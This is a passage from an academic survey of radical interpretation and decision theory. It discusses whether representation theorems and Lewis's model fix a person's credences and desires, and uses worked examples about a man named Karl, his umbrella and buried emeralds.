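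Standard representation theorems assume that people's values don't vary in this way, and Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, think the theorems probably misdescribe people like us for that reason. The insurance example supports them, since people often want money more when things go wrong, and this isn't irrational. An interpreter may still have good reason to reject some particular pattern of values, such as caring four times as much about everything whenever the weather is dry. But she would then be relying on a view about which desires are reasonable as well as on preferences.

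### Another mind or another notation?

Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000 that preferences that fit a probability function also fit credences that break the laws of probability, as long as the rule for combining credences with utilities changes too. In his example, an interpreter replaces every credence p with 9p + 1, so credences range from 1 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1. Karl's credence of 0.3 in rain becomes 3.7, and his 0.7 in dry weather becomes 7.3. These add up to 11, but his credence in "rain or dry" is 10.

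The new rule subtracts 1 from each credence before multiplying it by the utility. Under the old rule, before Karl looks at the sky, taking his umbrella has an expected utility of 6.8 and leaving it has 7. Under the new rule, the values are 2.7 × 4 + 6.3 × 8 = 61.2 for taking it and 2.7 × 0 + 6.3 × 10 = 63 for leaving it. Both are nine times what they were, so he still prefers to leave it.

The philosopher Alan Hájek treated Zynda's numbers as a genuine rival to probabilities. Probabilism says that rational credences obey the laws of probability as mathematicians define them, and Zynda's numbers violate those laws. *Realism and Representations* replies that Hájek's conclusion follows only if there is at most one correct way to represent credences with numbers. Credences are psychological states, and only the functions that represent them can obey or violate laws about numbers.

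The paper compares credences with lengths. A 2-metre rod and a 3-metre rod laid end to end reach 5 metres, so we normally add lengths. But we could also represent each length by 10 raised to the number of metres. The rods would then be assigned 100 and 1,000, and their combined length 100,000, so we would multiply these numbers instead of adding them. The rods would be unchanged, but we would have to rewrite the laws of physics that involve length, just as an interpreter who adopts Zynda's numbers has to rewrite the rule for expected utility.

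But any rival could be described as a change of notation if we were free to rewrite everything. *Realism and Representations* therefore proposes a test. Credences and utilities are independent in expected utility theory, so any admissible credences can be combined with any admissible utilities. Another theory describes the same minds in different notation only if it preserves this independence, a fixed rule converts each number in one theory into a number in the other, and corresponding credences and utilities always yield the same preferences.

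Zynda's numbers pass the test, since an interpreter can convert any credence by multiplying it by 9 and adding 1, and leave the utilities unchanged. The state-dependent rivals fail because the old utility alone doesn't determine the new one. In the weather example, winning £10 has an original utility of 10, which becomes 6.25 in rain and 25 in dry weather. The Jeffrey–Bolker rivals appear to fail as well. Rain and dry weather both start with a credence of 0.5, but when k is 0.5, one becomes 0.25 and the other 0.75. The changes in credence also depend on the desirabilities, another sign that the two assignments describe different minds.

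Attitudes to risk are a harder case. In rank-dependent theories, a person may give an uncertain prize more or less weight than their credence in it. Suppose Karl has a credence of 0.3 in rain and weights outcomes by his credences. A bet on rain that yields 10 or 0 is worth 3 to him. An interpreter can instead square each of his credences and add a tendency to weight outcomes by the square root of the new credence. Karl's credence in rain is then 0.09, but the bet is still worth √0.09 × 10 = 3. On the standard reading, the second interpretation describes a different mind, with less confidence in rain and a preference for long shots. *Realism and Representations* also allows another reading, on which the squared credence and the attitude to risk are two components of what the simpler theory represents as a single credence, though even then 0.09 alone wouldn't be equivalent to 0.3.

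Zynda himself drew a more radical conclusion. He suggested that someone who treats different representations as equivalent should regard only the features they all share as real. He thought these representations share the order of Karl's credences. On this view, there is a fact that Karl thinks dry weather more likely than rain, but no fact about how much more likely he thinks it is.

Meacham and Weisberg object that this leaves out too much. A person hardly has to think when choosing whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. She might have to think a little if the choice were between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. A natural explanation is that her credences are far apart in the first case and close together in the second. We also compare how confident different people are of the same thing, which can explain why one of them asserts it and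 another doesn't. Neither kind of comparison makes sense on Zynda's proposal.

His principle also seems to be mistaken. Addition in the metre scale can correspond to something real even though the alternative numbers for length don't add, because what a feature of a scale represents depends on the scale. If the principle applied to everything that yields the same preferences, even the order of Karl's credences would not count as real, because state-dependent rivals can change it. An interpreter could change 0.5 and 0.5 into 0.8 and 0.2, or into 0.2 and 0.8. For the problem of rival assignments, then, Zynda's numbers are like Fahrenheit temperatures, and only the state-dependent rivals threaten determinacy.

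### Having credences and being representable as having them

Even if only one representation fitted Karl's preferences, it might not describe his mind. Meacham and Weisberg point out that we can represent a bank machine as a human teller who never tires of work, even though it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes acquires the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but keeps all his old preferences. A representation theorem would still assign Holmes his old credences, because the assignment is based only on his preferences.

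A theorist could claim, as an empirical matter, that people have the credences and utilities in the representation. But people's preferences often violate the axioms. Many people would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although both trips save $10. The claim could be only that expected utility theory is approximately true, but Meacham and Weisberg think rank-dependent and similar theories predict people's choices better. A theorist could also limit the claim to people who satisfy all the axioms, but psychologists have no evidence about such people.

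The theorist could instead define credences and utilities as whatever the theorem assigns. On this definition, people who violate the axioms have no credences. People who satisfy them automatically maximise expected utility, so there is no point in advising them to do so. If the advice is really to have preferences that satisfy the axioms, Meacham and Weisberg answer that the theorem adds nothing to the argument, which began with the premise that people's preferences should satisfy them.

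Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, is less hostile to the definition. He contrasts a mentalistic reading of the theory, common among philosophers, which treats credences and utilities as psychologically real, with a behaviouristic reading, common among economists, on which they merely represent an agent's preferences. He argues that the mentalistic reading is better for describing people, but that we need the behaviouristic one to say how people ought to choose.

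The rival assignments mean different things on the behaviourist and mentalistic readings. For a behaviourist, credences of 0.5 and 0.8 in rain may be two ways of summarising the same preferences, and there is no further fact about which is correct. Lewis couldn't dismiss the question this way, because he took beliefs and desires to be real inner states. His question about their content belongs to the descriptive project, where Okasha also prefers the mentalistic reading.

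Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007) described a Zen monk who has credences but no preferences, because he is indifferent between all outcomes. If every outcome has a utility of 5, every act has an expected utility of 5 whatever his credences are, so his indifference fits every probability function equally well. He could still look at dark clouds and think that rain was likely. If so, his credences can't consist in his preferences.

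Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, reports that such examples have led many philosophers to give up on explaining partial belief through preference. Ramsey's original idea was broader than the examples may suggest. He described the degree of a belief as a causal property, roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". A belief can have this property even in someone who never has a reason to act.

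A functionalist can develop this into a reply, since Lewis tied a state's content to what it typically does. When the monk sees clouds, he may enter the same state that makes other people fetch their umbrellas when they want to stay dry. That state is a high credence in rain, and he has it although he doesn't mind getting wet. Likewise, if Holmes is in states that typically produce Moriarty's choices, a functionalist can agree that he has Moriarty's credences and utilities, even though his preferences have failed to follow them. The bank machine is different because its inner states don't play the many roles that a teller's beliefs and desires do.

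Elliott notes that Lewis understood typicality statistically, across actual and possible individuals in the state. This offers a possible reply to the objection that indifference would be typical in a species made up entirely of monks. A monk's state could still count as a high credence in rain because of the effects it would have in possible individuals who had preferences, even if no such individuals had ever existed.

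This reply is a good answer to the claim that a mind without preferences can't have credences. But it makes the monk's credences only as determinate as everyone else's. If the choices that his state typically produces fit both a credence of 0.5 in rain and a credence of 0.8 combined with different desires, appealing to typical people doesn't settle which credence he has.

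## Why behaviour does not reveal all of an agent's preferences

Representation theorems start from a person's preferences, whereas Lewis's model starts from what the person would do after each possible stream of evidence. To use a theorem against Lewis's rival assignments, an interpreter would first have to work out Karl's preferences from his behaviour. She can't, and one explanation is that the theorems cover preferences between acts that nobody could perform. Elliott thinks the main problem is a different one, which would remain even if Karl could perform any act.

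### Acts that no one could perform

Schwarz's gambles on the colour of unseen emeralds would reveal which colour Karl thinks more likely only if the interpreter already knows which of the two outcomes he prefers. To find out, she would offer him a choice between two acts, one that leads to the good outcome and one that leads to the bad outcome, regardless of the emeralds' colour. Decision theorists call these constant acts because each has the same outcome in every state of the world.

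Savage assumed that every way of assigning outcomes to states is an act. With two states and three outcomes, there are 3 × 3 = 9 acts, three of which are constant, meaning they have the same outcome in every state. With ten states, there are 59,049 acts. Many of these seem impossible. For example, it is hard to think of an act that would guarantee Karl a happy old age in every state, including those where he falls under a bus tomorrow. Schwarz adds that if outcomes are possible worlds, two alternative acts can never have exactly the same outcome. If Karl gambles and wins, he ends up in a world where he gambled, whereas the constant act would have left him in a world where he didn't.

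Elliott replies that constant acts need only be possible, not available to Karl now. If they were all available, he would choose the one that guaranteed the best outcome. Whether they are possible depends on how finely his desires divide up the outcomes. If he gives every world a different desirability, an act could guarantee an outcome only by settling every detail of the world, and no act does that. But if he cares only about whether he sings today, singing and keeping quiet are both constant acts. Lewis's proof applies in that case too, so the impossibility of constant acts can't be the whole reason why behaviour underdetermines what people believe.

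This reply makes constant acts possible, but it helps less with gambles. Savage's theory would also need an act that amounts to singing if the unseen emeralds are green and keeping quiet if they aren't, and Karl can't do that on purpose without finding out their colour. A shortage of suitable acts may therefore explain more than Elliott allows. But his main argument doesn't depend on this, because in it he grants the interpreter as many acts as she likes.

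### Changing the options and changing the evidence

Suppose a café serves tea, coffee and water, and Karl orders tea. We can ask what he would have ordered with different options, such as only coffee and water, or with different evidence, such as the smell of fresh coffee on the way in. To apply a representation theorem, an interpreter needs to know what Karl would choose from different options, since those choices seem to show how he ranks the drinks he turned down. Lewis's model specifies only what he would choose given different evidence. Elliott thinks this difference explains why the theorems and Lewis's proof don't conflict.

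Behaviour doesn't reveal all of an agent's preferences, for several familiar reasons. Karl's options depend partly on what he believes he can do, so the interpreter may not know what he rejected. If he orders tea, he likes it at least as much as the alternatives, but he may have been indifferent between tea and another option. And his choices on Monday and Tuesday don't show how Monday's options compare with Tuesday's. Elliott sets these problems aside by supposing that the interpreter knows Karl's options, that Karl is never indifferent between them, and that every option is available at all times.

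Suppose Karl ranks four options, from best to worst, as o1, o2, o3 and o4. He does o1, which shows that o1 is his favourite but not how he ranks the rest. If he learned only that he would do o2, o3 or o4, he would do o2. If he learned only that he would do o3 or o4, he would do o3. These two responses, together with his actual choice, would give the interpreter the whole ranking. What he learned wouldn't change his ranking of the remaining options, because under the evidential rule an option's value depends only on the worlds where he takes it, and the evidence eliminates none of the worlds where he takes one of them.

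But no one gets evidence like this through the senses. In Lewis's model, a stream of evidence is a full description of what Karl sees, hears, smells and so on, in order. No such description is equivalent to "Karl will do o2, o3 or o4". If Karl saw or heard something that made him give up o1, he would also learn other things from it, and these might change how he ranks the other options.

For example, suppose Karl is planning his Saturday and has a credence of 0.2 in rain:

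| Option | Desirability if dry | Desirability if it rains | Value before he looks outside | Value once he sees rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk in the hills | 11 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Swim in the lake | 9 | 3 | 7.8 | 3 |
| Visit the museum | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Stay at home | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A man goes for a walk if he doesn't look outside, but goes to the museum if he sees rain. An interpreter who thought the rain had only ruled out the walk would conclude that the museum had been his second choice all along, but his second choice was a swim.

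The interpreter could look for cleaner evidence. A notice that the footpath is closed for repairs might stop Karl from walking without affecting how he compares the lake with the museum. The notice can contain information beyond the fact that Karl won't walk, provided that information is irrelevant to his other options. But whether it is irrelevant depends on Karl's beliefs. He might think, for example, that the same workmen have closed the lake. The interpreter would therefore need to know his beliefs to know which evidence was clean, but she wanted his preferences in order to discover his beliefs.

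Elliott allows that behaviour reveals parts of Karl's preference ranking. But the interpreter can't read off the whole ranking first and then apply a theorem to it. She has to test complete assignments of beliefs and desires against everything Karl would do, as Lewis's condition of fit already requires.

Even if Karl could make any proposition true, his choices would not reveal all his preferences, because he would always bring about the best world that his evidence left open. If three worlds had desirabilities of 10, 6 and 0, his choices under enough different evidence would reveal their order. But they would never reveal whether he prefers the middle world to the proposition that either the best or the worst is actual. If he thinks the best and the worst equally likely, that proposition has a desirability of 5 and he prefers the middle world. If he thinks the best twice as likely as the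 worst, it has a desirability of about 6.7 and he prefers the proposition. He never has to choose between the two, because he can bring about the best world whenever it is still possible.

In this example, each class of equivalent worlds contains only one world, so an interpreter has no worlds to swap and cannot use Lewis's proof to construct rival interpretations. Yet different credences still fit everything Karl would do. This supports Elliott's warning that fit with behaviour may leave even more undetermined than Lewis showed.

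### Choices from hypothetical menus

An interpreter who knows all the physical facts might also know what Karl would do if his options were different. Many economists and philosophers have hoped to define preference in terms of such hypothetical choices. According to what Elliott calls the revelation hypothesis, Karl prefers A to B if and only if he would choose A if A and B were his only options.

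Elliott argues that what an agent would choose if he had only two options doesn't reliably show which of them he prefers now. Suppose Karl has a hundred options, since at any moment he could dance, sing a ballad or do many other things, and he ranks one of them 83rd and another 84th. If these became his only options but his beliefs stayed the same, he would still try to do his favourite, because he wouldn't know that it was unavailable. He would choose between the two only if he found out that they were all he had left. That discovery would astonish him and force him to rethink how the world works, so his choice after making it would be a poor guide to his current preferences.

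The problem can arise even if Karl loses only one option. In Elliott's example, Karl is cycling along a two-lane path when he sees another cyclist coming towards him in his lane. He would most like to change lanes, and he would rather continue and let the other cyclist go round him than stop. But if he discovered that he couldn't change lanes, he might suspect that the other cyclist couldn't either, and so he might stop.

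Suppose stopping has a desirability of 2, and continuing has a desirability of 8 if the other cyclist goes round Karl and −100 if they collide. If Karl's credence that the other cyclist will go round is 0.97, continuing has a value of 0.97 × 8 − 0.03 × 100 = 4.76, so he prefers it to stopping. If the discovery lowers that credence to 0.8, the value of continuing falls to 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 100 = −13.6, and he stops. The hypothesis would then imply that he had preferred stopping from the beginning.

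A defender could limit the hypothesis to small changes. If a café runs out of tea, customers usually learn nothing about the coffee, so their orders show how they rank the other drinks. Elliott accepts such cases, but the interpreter needs Karl's ranking of everything. She would also need to know that Karl regards the change as small.

Another possible defence is to have Karl rank his options before he loses any. Someone could ask him to list them in order, and tell him that she will then draw two at random and hold him to whichever he ranked higher. This avoids the trouble with the cyclist, because Karl makes the list while all his options are still open. But the list reveals his preferences only if he understands and believes the instructions and thinks the draw won't tell him anything. Hearing the instructions is also just more evidence, and writing the list is just more behaviour. Lewis's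 proof already covers both, so the Karl with swapped beliefs about emeralds would write the same list.

Elliott's argument therefore refutes the revelation hypothesis as a general definition of preference. Choices from a reduced menu can still be evidence of what someone wants, as long as the interpreter accounts for what that person has learned about the menu.

### Davidson's uninterpreted sentences

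The American philosopher Donald Davidson, who developed his own theory of interpretation alongside Lewis's, hoped to identify a person's preferences without first knowing what the person thinks. Rabinowicz's *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation* traces this project through Davidson's papers from 1980 onwards. Davidson objected that Ramsey's method presupposes too much, because an interpreter who offers Karl a bet must already know how Karl understands it. He preferred Jeffrey's theory, which applies to anything that can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". This let him replace the theory's propositions with sentences of Karl's own language. The interpreter can observe that Karl would rather one sentence were true than another, even if the interpreter doesn't know what either sentence means.

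She then works out which of Karl's words mean "and", "or" and "not", and uses Jeffrey's method to give each sentence a credence and a desirability. Finally, she uses Karl's surroundings and the principle of charity to work out what the sentences mean. For example, suppose she tentatively takes one sentence to mean that there is a patter on the roof. If accepting it makes Karl more confident of a second sentence, that second sentence may mean that it is raining.

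Davidson first looked for a word meaning "not both". Logicians call this connective the Sheffer stroke, and can define "and", "or" and "not" in terms of it. "Not both p and p" means "not p", and "not both q and not q" is a tautology, a sentence that is true whatever happens. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a tautology is a weighted average of the desirabilities of any sentence and its negation, so the two can't both be more desirable than the tautology, or both less. The interpreter therefore looks for a word that makes Karl's preferences follow this pattern.

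Davidson had earlier relied on a different pattern, in which an agent who prefers p to q must rank "either p or q, but not both" between them in desirability. The Swedish logician Stig Kanger showed him in 1979 that this is wrong. In Rabinowicz's example, three equally likely possibilities have desirabilities of 0, 2 and 3. Let p be true in the possibilities worth 0 and 2, and q in those worth 0 and 3. Then p has a desirability of 1 and q has 1.5. Exactly one of them is true in the possibilities worth 2 and 3, so "either p or q, but not both" has a desirability of 2.5, which is higher than either.

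Rabinowicz shows that Davidson's final test also has gaps. A word meaning "neither p nor q" passes it, because the interpreter would mistake a contradiction for a tautology. Contradictions have no desirability in Jeffrey's theory, so Karl has no preferences that could expose the mistake. An extra condition excludes this word, but a word meaning "it is improbable that both" might still pass. Rabinowicz suggests that the interpreter could adopt a hypothesis about the word and abandon it if Karl's other preferences don't fit Jeffrey's theory. This seems reasonable, since scientists often test several assumptions together.

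Rabinowicz considers it more serious that a language has too few sentences for the representation theorem of Jeffrey's theory. The theorem requires that for every consistent proposition there is a stronger consistent one, and that for any set of propositions, even an infinite one, some proposition is exactly as strong as all of them together. The sentences of a language can be put in a numbered list, and no collection that can be listed this way meets both requirements. The theorem might still hold approximately for a rich enough language, but Rabinowicz notes that proving this would be hard and that Davidson never tried.

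Rabinowicz mentions in a note that the theorem needs the two requirements only to prove that some credences and desirabilities fit the preferences, not to prove how far these are unique. An interpretationist who already assumes that some beliefs and desires underlie Karl's preferences may therefore not need the two requirements.

### A trilemma for interpretationists

In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* (2021), Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no existing representation theorem can show what interpretationists need it to show, that the physical facts settle what Karl believes and wants. Such a theorem would have to apply to ordinary people, start from information that the physical facts supply, and leave only the correct assignment of beliefs and desires. They argue that every existing theorem fails to meet at least one of these requirements. They assume that there is a fact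 about what Karl believes, so they count a theorem as failing if it leaves several assignments tied, unless his beliefs really are indefinite.

#### Theorems that leave the assignment open

Jeffrey's theory makes relatively modest demands on preferences, but it can leave open even which of two propositions Karl thinks more likely. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson compare the proposition that Karl will have a successful career and it will snow in London in December 2020 with the same proposition about Copenhagen. Suppose he would especially like snow in London. On a scale where a tautology has a desirability of 0, the London proposition has a credence of 0.2 and a desirability of 2, and the Copenhagen one has a credence of 0.25 and a desirability of 1. With k = 0.5, the transformation that Bolker and Gödel found multiplies each credence by 1 plus half the proposition's desirability. The new credences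 are 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for London and 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 for Copenhagen. As long as nothing has a desirability of −2 or lower on the original scale, Karl's preferences are the same on both assignments, but he finds the London proposition more likely only on the second.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson overstate how often such a reversal is possible. They say it is possible for any two logically independent propositions, provided that neither is close to impossible or close to neutral in desirability. But if Karl finds snow in either place equally desirable, the transformation multiplies both credences by the same number, so snow in Copenhagen keeps the higher credence. Still, people are rarely indifferent to everything that distinguishes two propositions, so many reversals remain possible.

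For Davidson, this uncertainty about credences also makes the meanings of words uncertain. Suppose one assignment gives Karl a credence of 0.6 in one sentence and 0.4 in another, and a second assignment reverses them. If he holds a sentence true when his credence in it is above 0.5, the assignments differ on which sentence he holds true. Under the principle of charity, the interpreter translates Karl so that the sentences he holds true come out true as far as possible, so the two assignments may lead her to different translations. Davidson compared such leftover freedom to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but unlike those scales, which order temperatures the same way, these assignments differ on which sentence Karl finds more likely.

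An interpretationist's best answer is that preferences don't have to determine what an agent believes and desires on their own. Elliott is clearly right that Lewis never said they did, and that he relied on further principles about evidence and about which beliefs and desires are reasonable. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's objection still counts against anyone who hopes that a theorem will make those principles unnecessary.

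#### Theorems that don't apply to ordinary people

Savage's theorem requires an agent to have preferences about a constant act for every outcome, meaning an act that leads to that outcome whatever the state of the world. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu proved a similar theorem in 2018 that needs only two constant acts. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think even two are too many. Suppose Karl gives some credence to a meteorite strike that will soon kill everyone. A constant act would then need to have the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. Karl could perform such an act if he cared only about singing, but someone who cares about the survival of humanity could not. If having beliefs required preferences about such acts, most people would have no beliefs.

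Elliott answers by distinguishing the demands of a theory from the axioms of a theorem about it. Jeffrey's theorem requires preferences about infinitely many propositions, but his decision theory does not. If Karl has only ever compared a picnic, a film and an afternoon of gardening, he satisfies the theory as long as some credences and desirabilities produce his ranking. The extra axioms help prove the theorem, and Karl can have beliefs without satisfying them. This seems to fully answer the charge that interpretationism denies beliefs to ordinary people. However, it gives up uniqueness, because without the extra axioms many different credences and desirabilities usually fit the same preferences.

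#### Theorems that need information about the mind

Other ways of narrowing down the assignments in Jeffrey's theory require more than preferences between ordinary propositions. Joyce's solution needs comparative beliefs, which the interpreter is still trying to discover, and Richard Bradley's needs preferences between conditionals. For example, Karl might prefer "if the main course is chicken, the host serves white wine" to "if the main course is beef, the host serves beer". Hattiangadi and Stefánsson say that no choice could reveal this preference. An interpreter can offer him chicken with white wine or beef with beer, but his choice would only reveal which meal he prefers. Davidson's method doesn't help the interpreter find the word for "if" either, because Bradley's conditionals can't be defined in terms of "not both".

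Some choices might reveal such a preference. A host who hasn't decided on the main course could let Karl choose which of two promises she makes, one about the wine and one about the beer. His choice would be some evidence of which conditional he prefers. But the interpreter would have to know that he understood the promises as conditionals, which is again information about what he thinks.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also object that Lewis's principle of charity can't supply the missing information. To judge whether Karl's beliefs are reasonable given his evidence, the interpreter must know what his evidence is and what he believed before he got it. Elliott replies that she can settle these things together, by looking for the assignment of experiences, options, beliefs and desires that does best as a whole. For example, suppose round things typically cause a certain state in Karl, but the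 state doesn't lead to the beliefs and behaviour one would expect from someone who has experienced something round. The interpreter then has reason not to regard the state as an experience of something round.

Elliott applies this method to Williams's option-fatalist, an invented character who is always certain that the only thing she can do is what she in fact does. Behaviour can never count against the interpretation of someone as an option-fatalist, because on that interpretation she never has an alternative that might have been better, but her evidence can count against it, since a reasonable person who has led a normal life would not end up with such beliefs. This is a good reply to the charge of circularity, just as two equations can be solved together without first knowing either unknown. But it excludes the option-fatalist only given a view about which beliefs are reasonable before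 any evidence comes in, and representation theorems don't supply such a view.

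## Whether a richer account of functional role removes the rivals

Elliott's answer to the charge of circularity relies on Karl's states constraining one another's interpretation. With enough such constraints, perhaps only one assignment would remain. Lewis's model seems to have few of them, because it connects evidence, beliefs, desires and behaviour but leaves out most other things that go on in a person.

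### States and their successors

The model does link Karl's states over time, as the breakfast example showed. Elliott builds these links into a full statement of Lewis's principle of fit. A physical state S may receive the assignment (C, V) only if:

- after any evidence E, someone who had been in S would behave in a way that C(· | E) and V rank at least as high as any alternative;
- whenever evidence E would turn S into another state, that state receives C(· | E) and V;
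- whenever evidence E would turn an earlier state into S, the earlier state receives V and some credences that become C when conditionalised on E.

Suppose an interpreter gives Karl the original assignment before the geologist writes to him and the swapped one after he reads that the emeralds next door are green. On this interpretation, Karl goes from 90 per cent confidence that his own stones are green to 99 per cent confidence that they aren't. Both assignments correctly predict that he will dig after this letter. But conditionalising the original credences on the letter gives a credence of 0.99 that his stones are green, so the full principle excludes this combination. What Karl would have done if the letter had reported another colour also constrains the interpretation of his state before it arrived, and therefore of his state now.

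A wholesale swap still passes. Let f be the exchange, and let C′ be the credences that result from it. Evidence E contains all or none of each class of equivalent worlds, so the exchange only moves credence around inside E and leaves C(E) unchanged. For any world w in E, then,

C′(f(w) | E) = C(w) / C(E) = C(w | E)

The interpreter gets the same result whether she conditionalises first or swaps first. If she swaps the assignment for every state, each successor state receives the updated assignment that the principle requires. If she misinterprets one state, she must misinterpret all the states connected with it in a matching way, but she can do that consistently.

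### What Lewis left out

Lewis gave no argument for his conjecture that perverse assignments would survive in a more realistic model, so the omissions need checking individually.

One of them is change in basic desires. Suppose Karl tires of sending green stones, and after the tenth crate their desirability to him falls from 10 to 4. On the swapped assignment, he tires of sending stones of other colours, and their desirability falls from 10 to 4. The value of digging drops from 9 to 3.6 on both assignments. Only a psychological law about particular contents, like the one in the case of the loving couple, would distinguish the two assignments.

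Intentions come between desires and behaviour. According to Lewis, an intention to raise one's hand should typically cause the hand to go up, and beliefs and desires that favour raising it should typically cause the intention. Karl's intention to dig meets both conditions on either assignment, since both rank digging highest. But he also intends to get stones of a particular colour to the cutter, and that colour is green on the original assignment and some other colour on the swapped one. If the stones that arrive are typically green, a requirement that intentions typically succeed would rule out the swapped assignment. That requirement is plausible for raising a hand but not for distant results, since alchemists intended to make gold and never did.

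Lewis also left out egocentric content, meaning beliefs about who, where and when one is. To include it, we can spread credence over possible individuals instead of worlds. An interpreter can then swap individuals who have the same evidence and behave in the same way, which gives her more rivals. For example, a world might contain two planets that look alike to their inhabitants, with a Karl on each and green emeralds under only one. Swapping individuals can change which planet Karl thinks he is on, which swapping worlds can't do. Beliefs about the time need a more complicated rule than conditionalisation, since they have to change as time passes, but there is no obvious reason why that rule would treat the colour of buried emeralds specially.

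Beliefs and desires must also cause the behaviour they justify. The swapped assignment meets this requirement because both assignments describe the same physical state. If that state causes Karl to dig, it does so under both descriptions.

Limited logical ability is a harder case. Looser standards of coherence allow more assignments of beliefs and desires, but people's mistakes might also be evidence of what they think. "All emeralds are green" seems a simpler thought than "the emeralds whose colour I learn are green and the others aren't". If people are slow and careless with complicated thoughts, then quick and accurate reasoning would be evidence for the simpler one. But the interpreter would need a standard of simplicity, and Lewis's own candidate, the naturalness of properties, constrains contents and is not part of a state's functional role. His conjecture therefore looks right about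 most of the list, and where it is open to doubt, facts about particular contents would help to rule out the rivals.

### Separate beliefs and desires

Lewis's proof treats Karl's beliefs and desires as a single state. If they are separate parts of his total state, the same belief state can occur with different desire states, in Karl at other times or in other people. An assignment then has to work for every combination.

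Elliott uses his class of three worlds to show how this could help. The original assignment has desirabilities of 3, 6 and 9, and his replacement has 7, 7 and 5, but both give the class an average of 7. Combining the original credences with the replacement desirabilities gives an average of 6, and combining the replacement credences with the original desirabilities gives 4.5.

Suppose Anna shares Karl's desire state but gives all her credence in this class to the third world. The original scheme gives the class an average desirability of 9 for her. On the replacement scheme, their shared desire state gives no world in the class more than 7, so no credences could produce an average of 9. If she has an alternative worth 8, the two schemes predict different choices. The assignment that makes Karl certain his emeralds aren't green fails for a similar reason. It gives digging up stones of other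 colours a desirability of 9, so whatever number it gives green stones, digging can't be worth 10 to someone who is sure the stones are green and 0 to someone who is sure they aren't.

The swap survives, however, if the interpreter applies it to every belief state and every desire state. Here A and B are belief states, and D and E are desire states:

| States | Original reading | Swapped reading | Value of digging on both |
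|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 0.9 in green, wants green | 0.1 in green, wants other colours | 9 |
| A and E | 0.9 in green, wants other colours | 0.1 in green, wants green | 1 |
| B and D | 0.2 in green, wants green | 0.8 in green, wants other colours | 2 |
| B and E | 0.2 in green, wants other colours | 0.8 in green, wants green | 8 |

Elliott concludes that separate states can't distinguish between rearrangements of the same numbers. His further claim, that any other rival would produce a different pattern of desirabilities across such combinations, seems too strong. Suppose an interpreter replaces every credence c in green with 0.1 + 0.8c, so that 0.9 becomes 0.82 and 0.2 becomes 0.26. On this scheme, nobody is ever more than 90 per cent sure of the colour of a stone they will never see. The interpreter also replaces the desirabilities of 10 and 0 with 11.25 and −1.25. For states A and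 D, digging is still worth 0.82 × 11.25 − 0.18 × 1.25 = 9, and the other three values in the table also stay the same.

Assuming separate states therefore excludes some of the most extreme rivals but not the swap. It also settles how the belief system splits up, which Lewis left open. He wrote in a 1986 letter, quoted by Elliott, that folk psychology gives "no good guidance" on this.

### Sentences in the head

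Perhaps beliefs have finer structure than this. Suppose Karl's brain contains an inner word that occurs both when he sees a green emerald and when he thinks about the buried emeralds. On the original reading, the word means "green". The swapped reading seems to require that the word mean "green" in thoughts about stones he has seen and other colours in thoughts about stones he hasn't.

In fact the interpreter can give the word a single meaning. A thing is green* if it is green and Karl at some time learns its colour, or if it isn't green and he never learns its colour. If the inner word means "green*" throughout, Karl's inner sentence about the buried emeralds, whose colour he never learns, is true only if they aren't green. Lewis expected such interpretations and wrote, about someone doing arithmetic, that an interpreter can perversely misread whatever is written in the person's brain.

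The best argument that inner words would help is Chalmers's proposal about metres, which he extends to colours. On this proposal, the inner word would take its content from perception. The step from seeing that a thing is red to judging that it is red preserves truth, and a theory of content can require this, so the proposal doesn't depend on perception and thought sharing a code, which many philosophers deny.

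Everything Karl sees to be green is also green*, so the step from seeing to judging preserves truth on both readings. Inner words alone therefore don't exclude the swap. They would if there were also some reason why Karl's perceptual state represents green and not green*, which is the point at issue in Williams's reply about metres. Even then, the solution would apply only to people whose thoughts have parts. If someone's beliefs worked more like a map, her opinion about the buried stones would remain indeterminate.

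Stalnaker suspects that Lewis needs inner sentences more than he admitted. A rule that words should stand for natural properties clearly applies to a theory written in sentences, but an interpreter who has only a pattern of behaviour has no words to apply it to. Stalnaker considers a substitute rule that would allow only those belief states that some properly interpreted theory could express, but he doubts that it would exclude enough.

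### What is typical of a kind

Lewis appeals to typical roles to explain how a faulty calculator can store a number and a Zen monk can have credences. This appeal also excludes some assignments of beliefs and desires. Suppose a brain injury makes Karl drop his spade whenever he is in the state that, in everyone else, goes with wanting to send off green stones. An interpreter who considered only Karl might conclude that he wanted to leave the stones in the ground. If she considers his kind, she will conclude that he wants to send them off and that the injury interferes.

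But as Elliott says, she has to interpret the kind before she can interpret Karl. She can swap the assignment for everyone at once, so typical roles give her more to interpret without reducing the number of solutions. The gem cutter will see stones that Karl never sees, but this doesn't prevent the swap, because each person's evidence determines which possibilities an interpreter can exchange for that person. The swapped scheme gives each person strange expectations about the stones whose colour that person never learns, and these are different stones for the cutter and for Karl.

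### Beliefs as signs of how things are

None of these additions connects Karl's thoughts to the buried stones themselves. Tang's *Intentionality and Partial Belief* examines two theories that explain content through relations to the world. In *Inquiry*, Stalnaker treated belief as a kind of indication. Ten rings in a trunk indicate that a tree is ten years old because, under optimal conditions, a tree has ten rings only if it is ten years old, and has them because it is that old. In the same way, a woman believes there is a pond to her right if she is in a state that, under optimal conditions, she would be in only if there were a pond there, and would be in because of that fact or something that entails it. Her belief can still be false if conditions are not optimal, for example if she has left her glasses at home or somebody has put up mirrors to confuse her.

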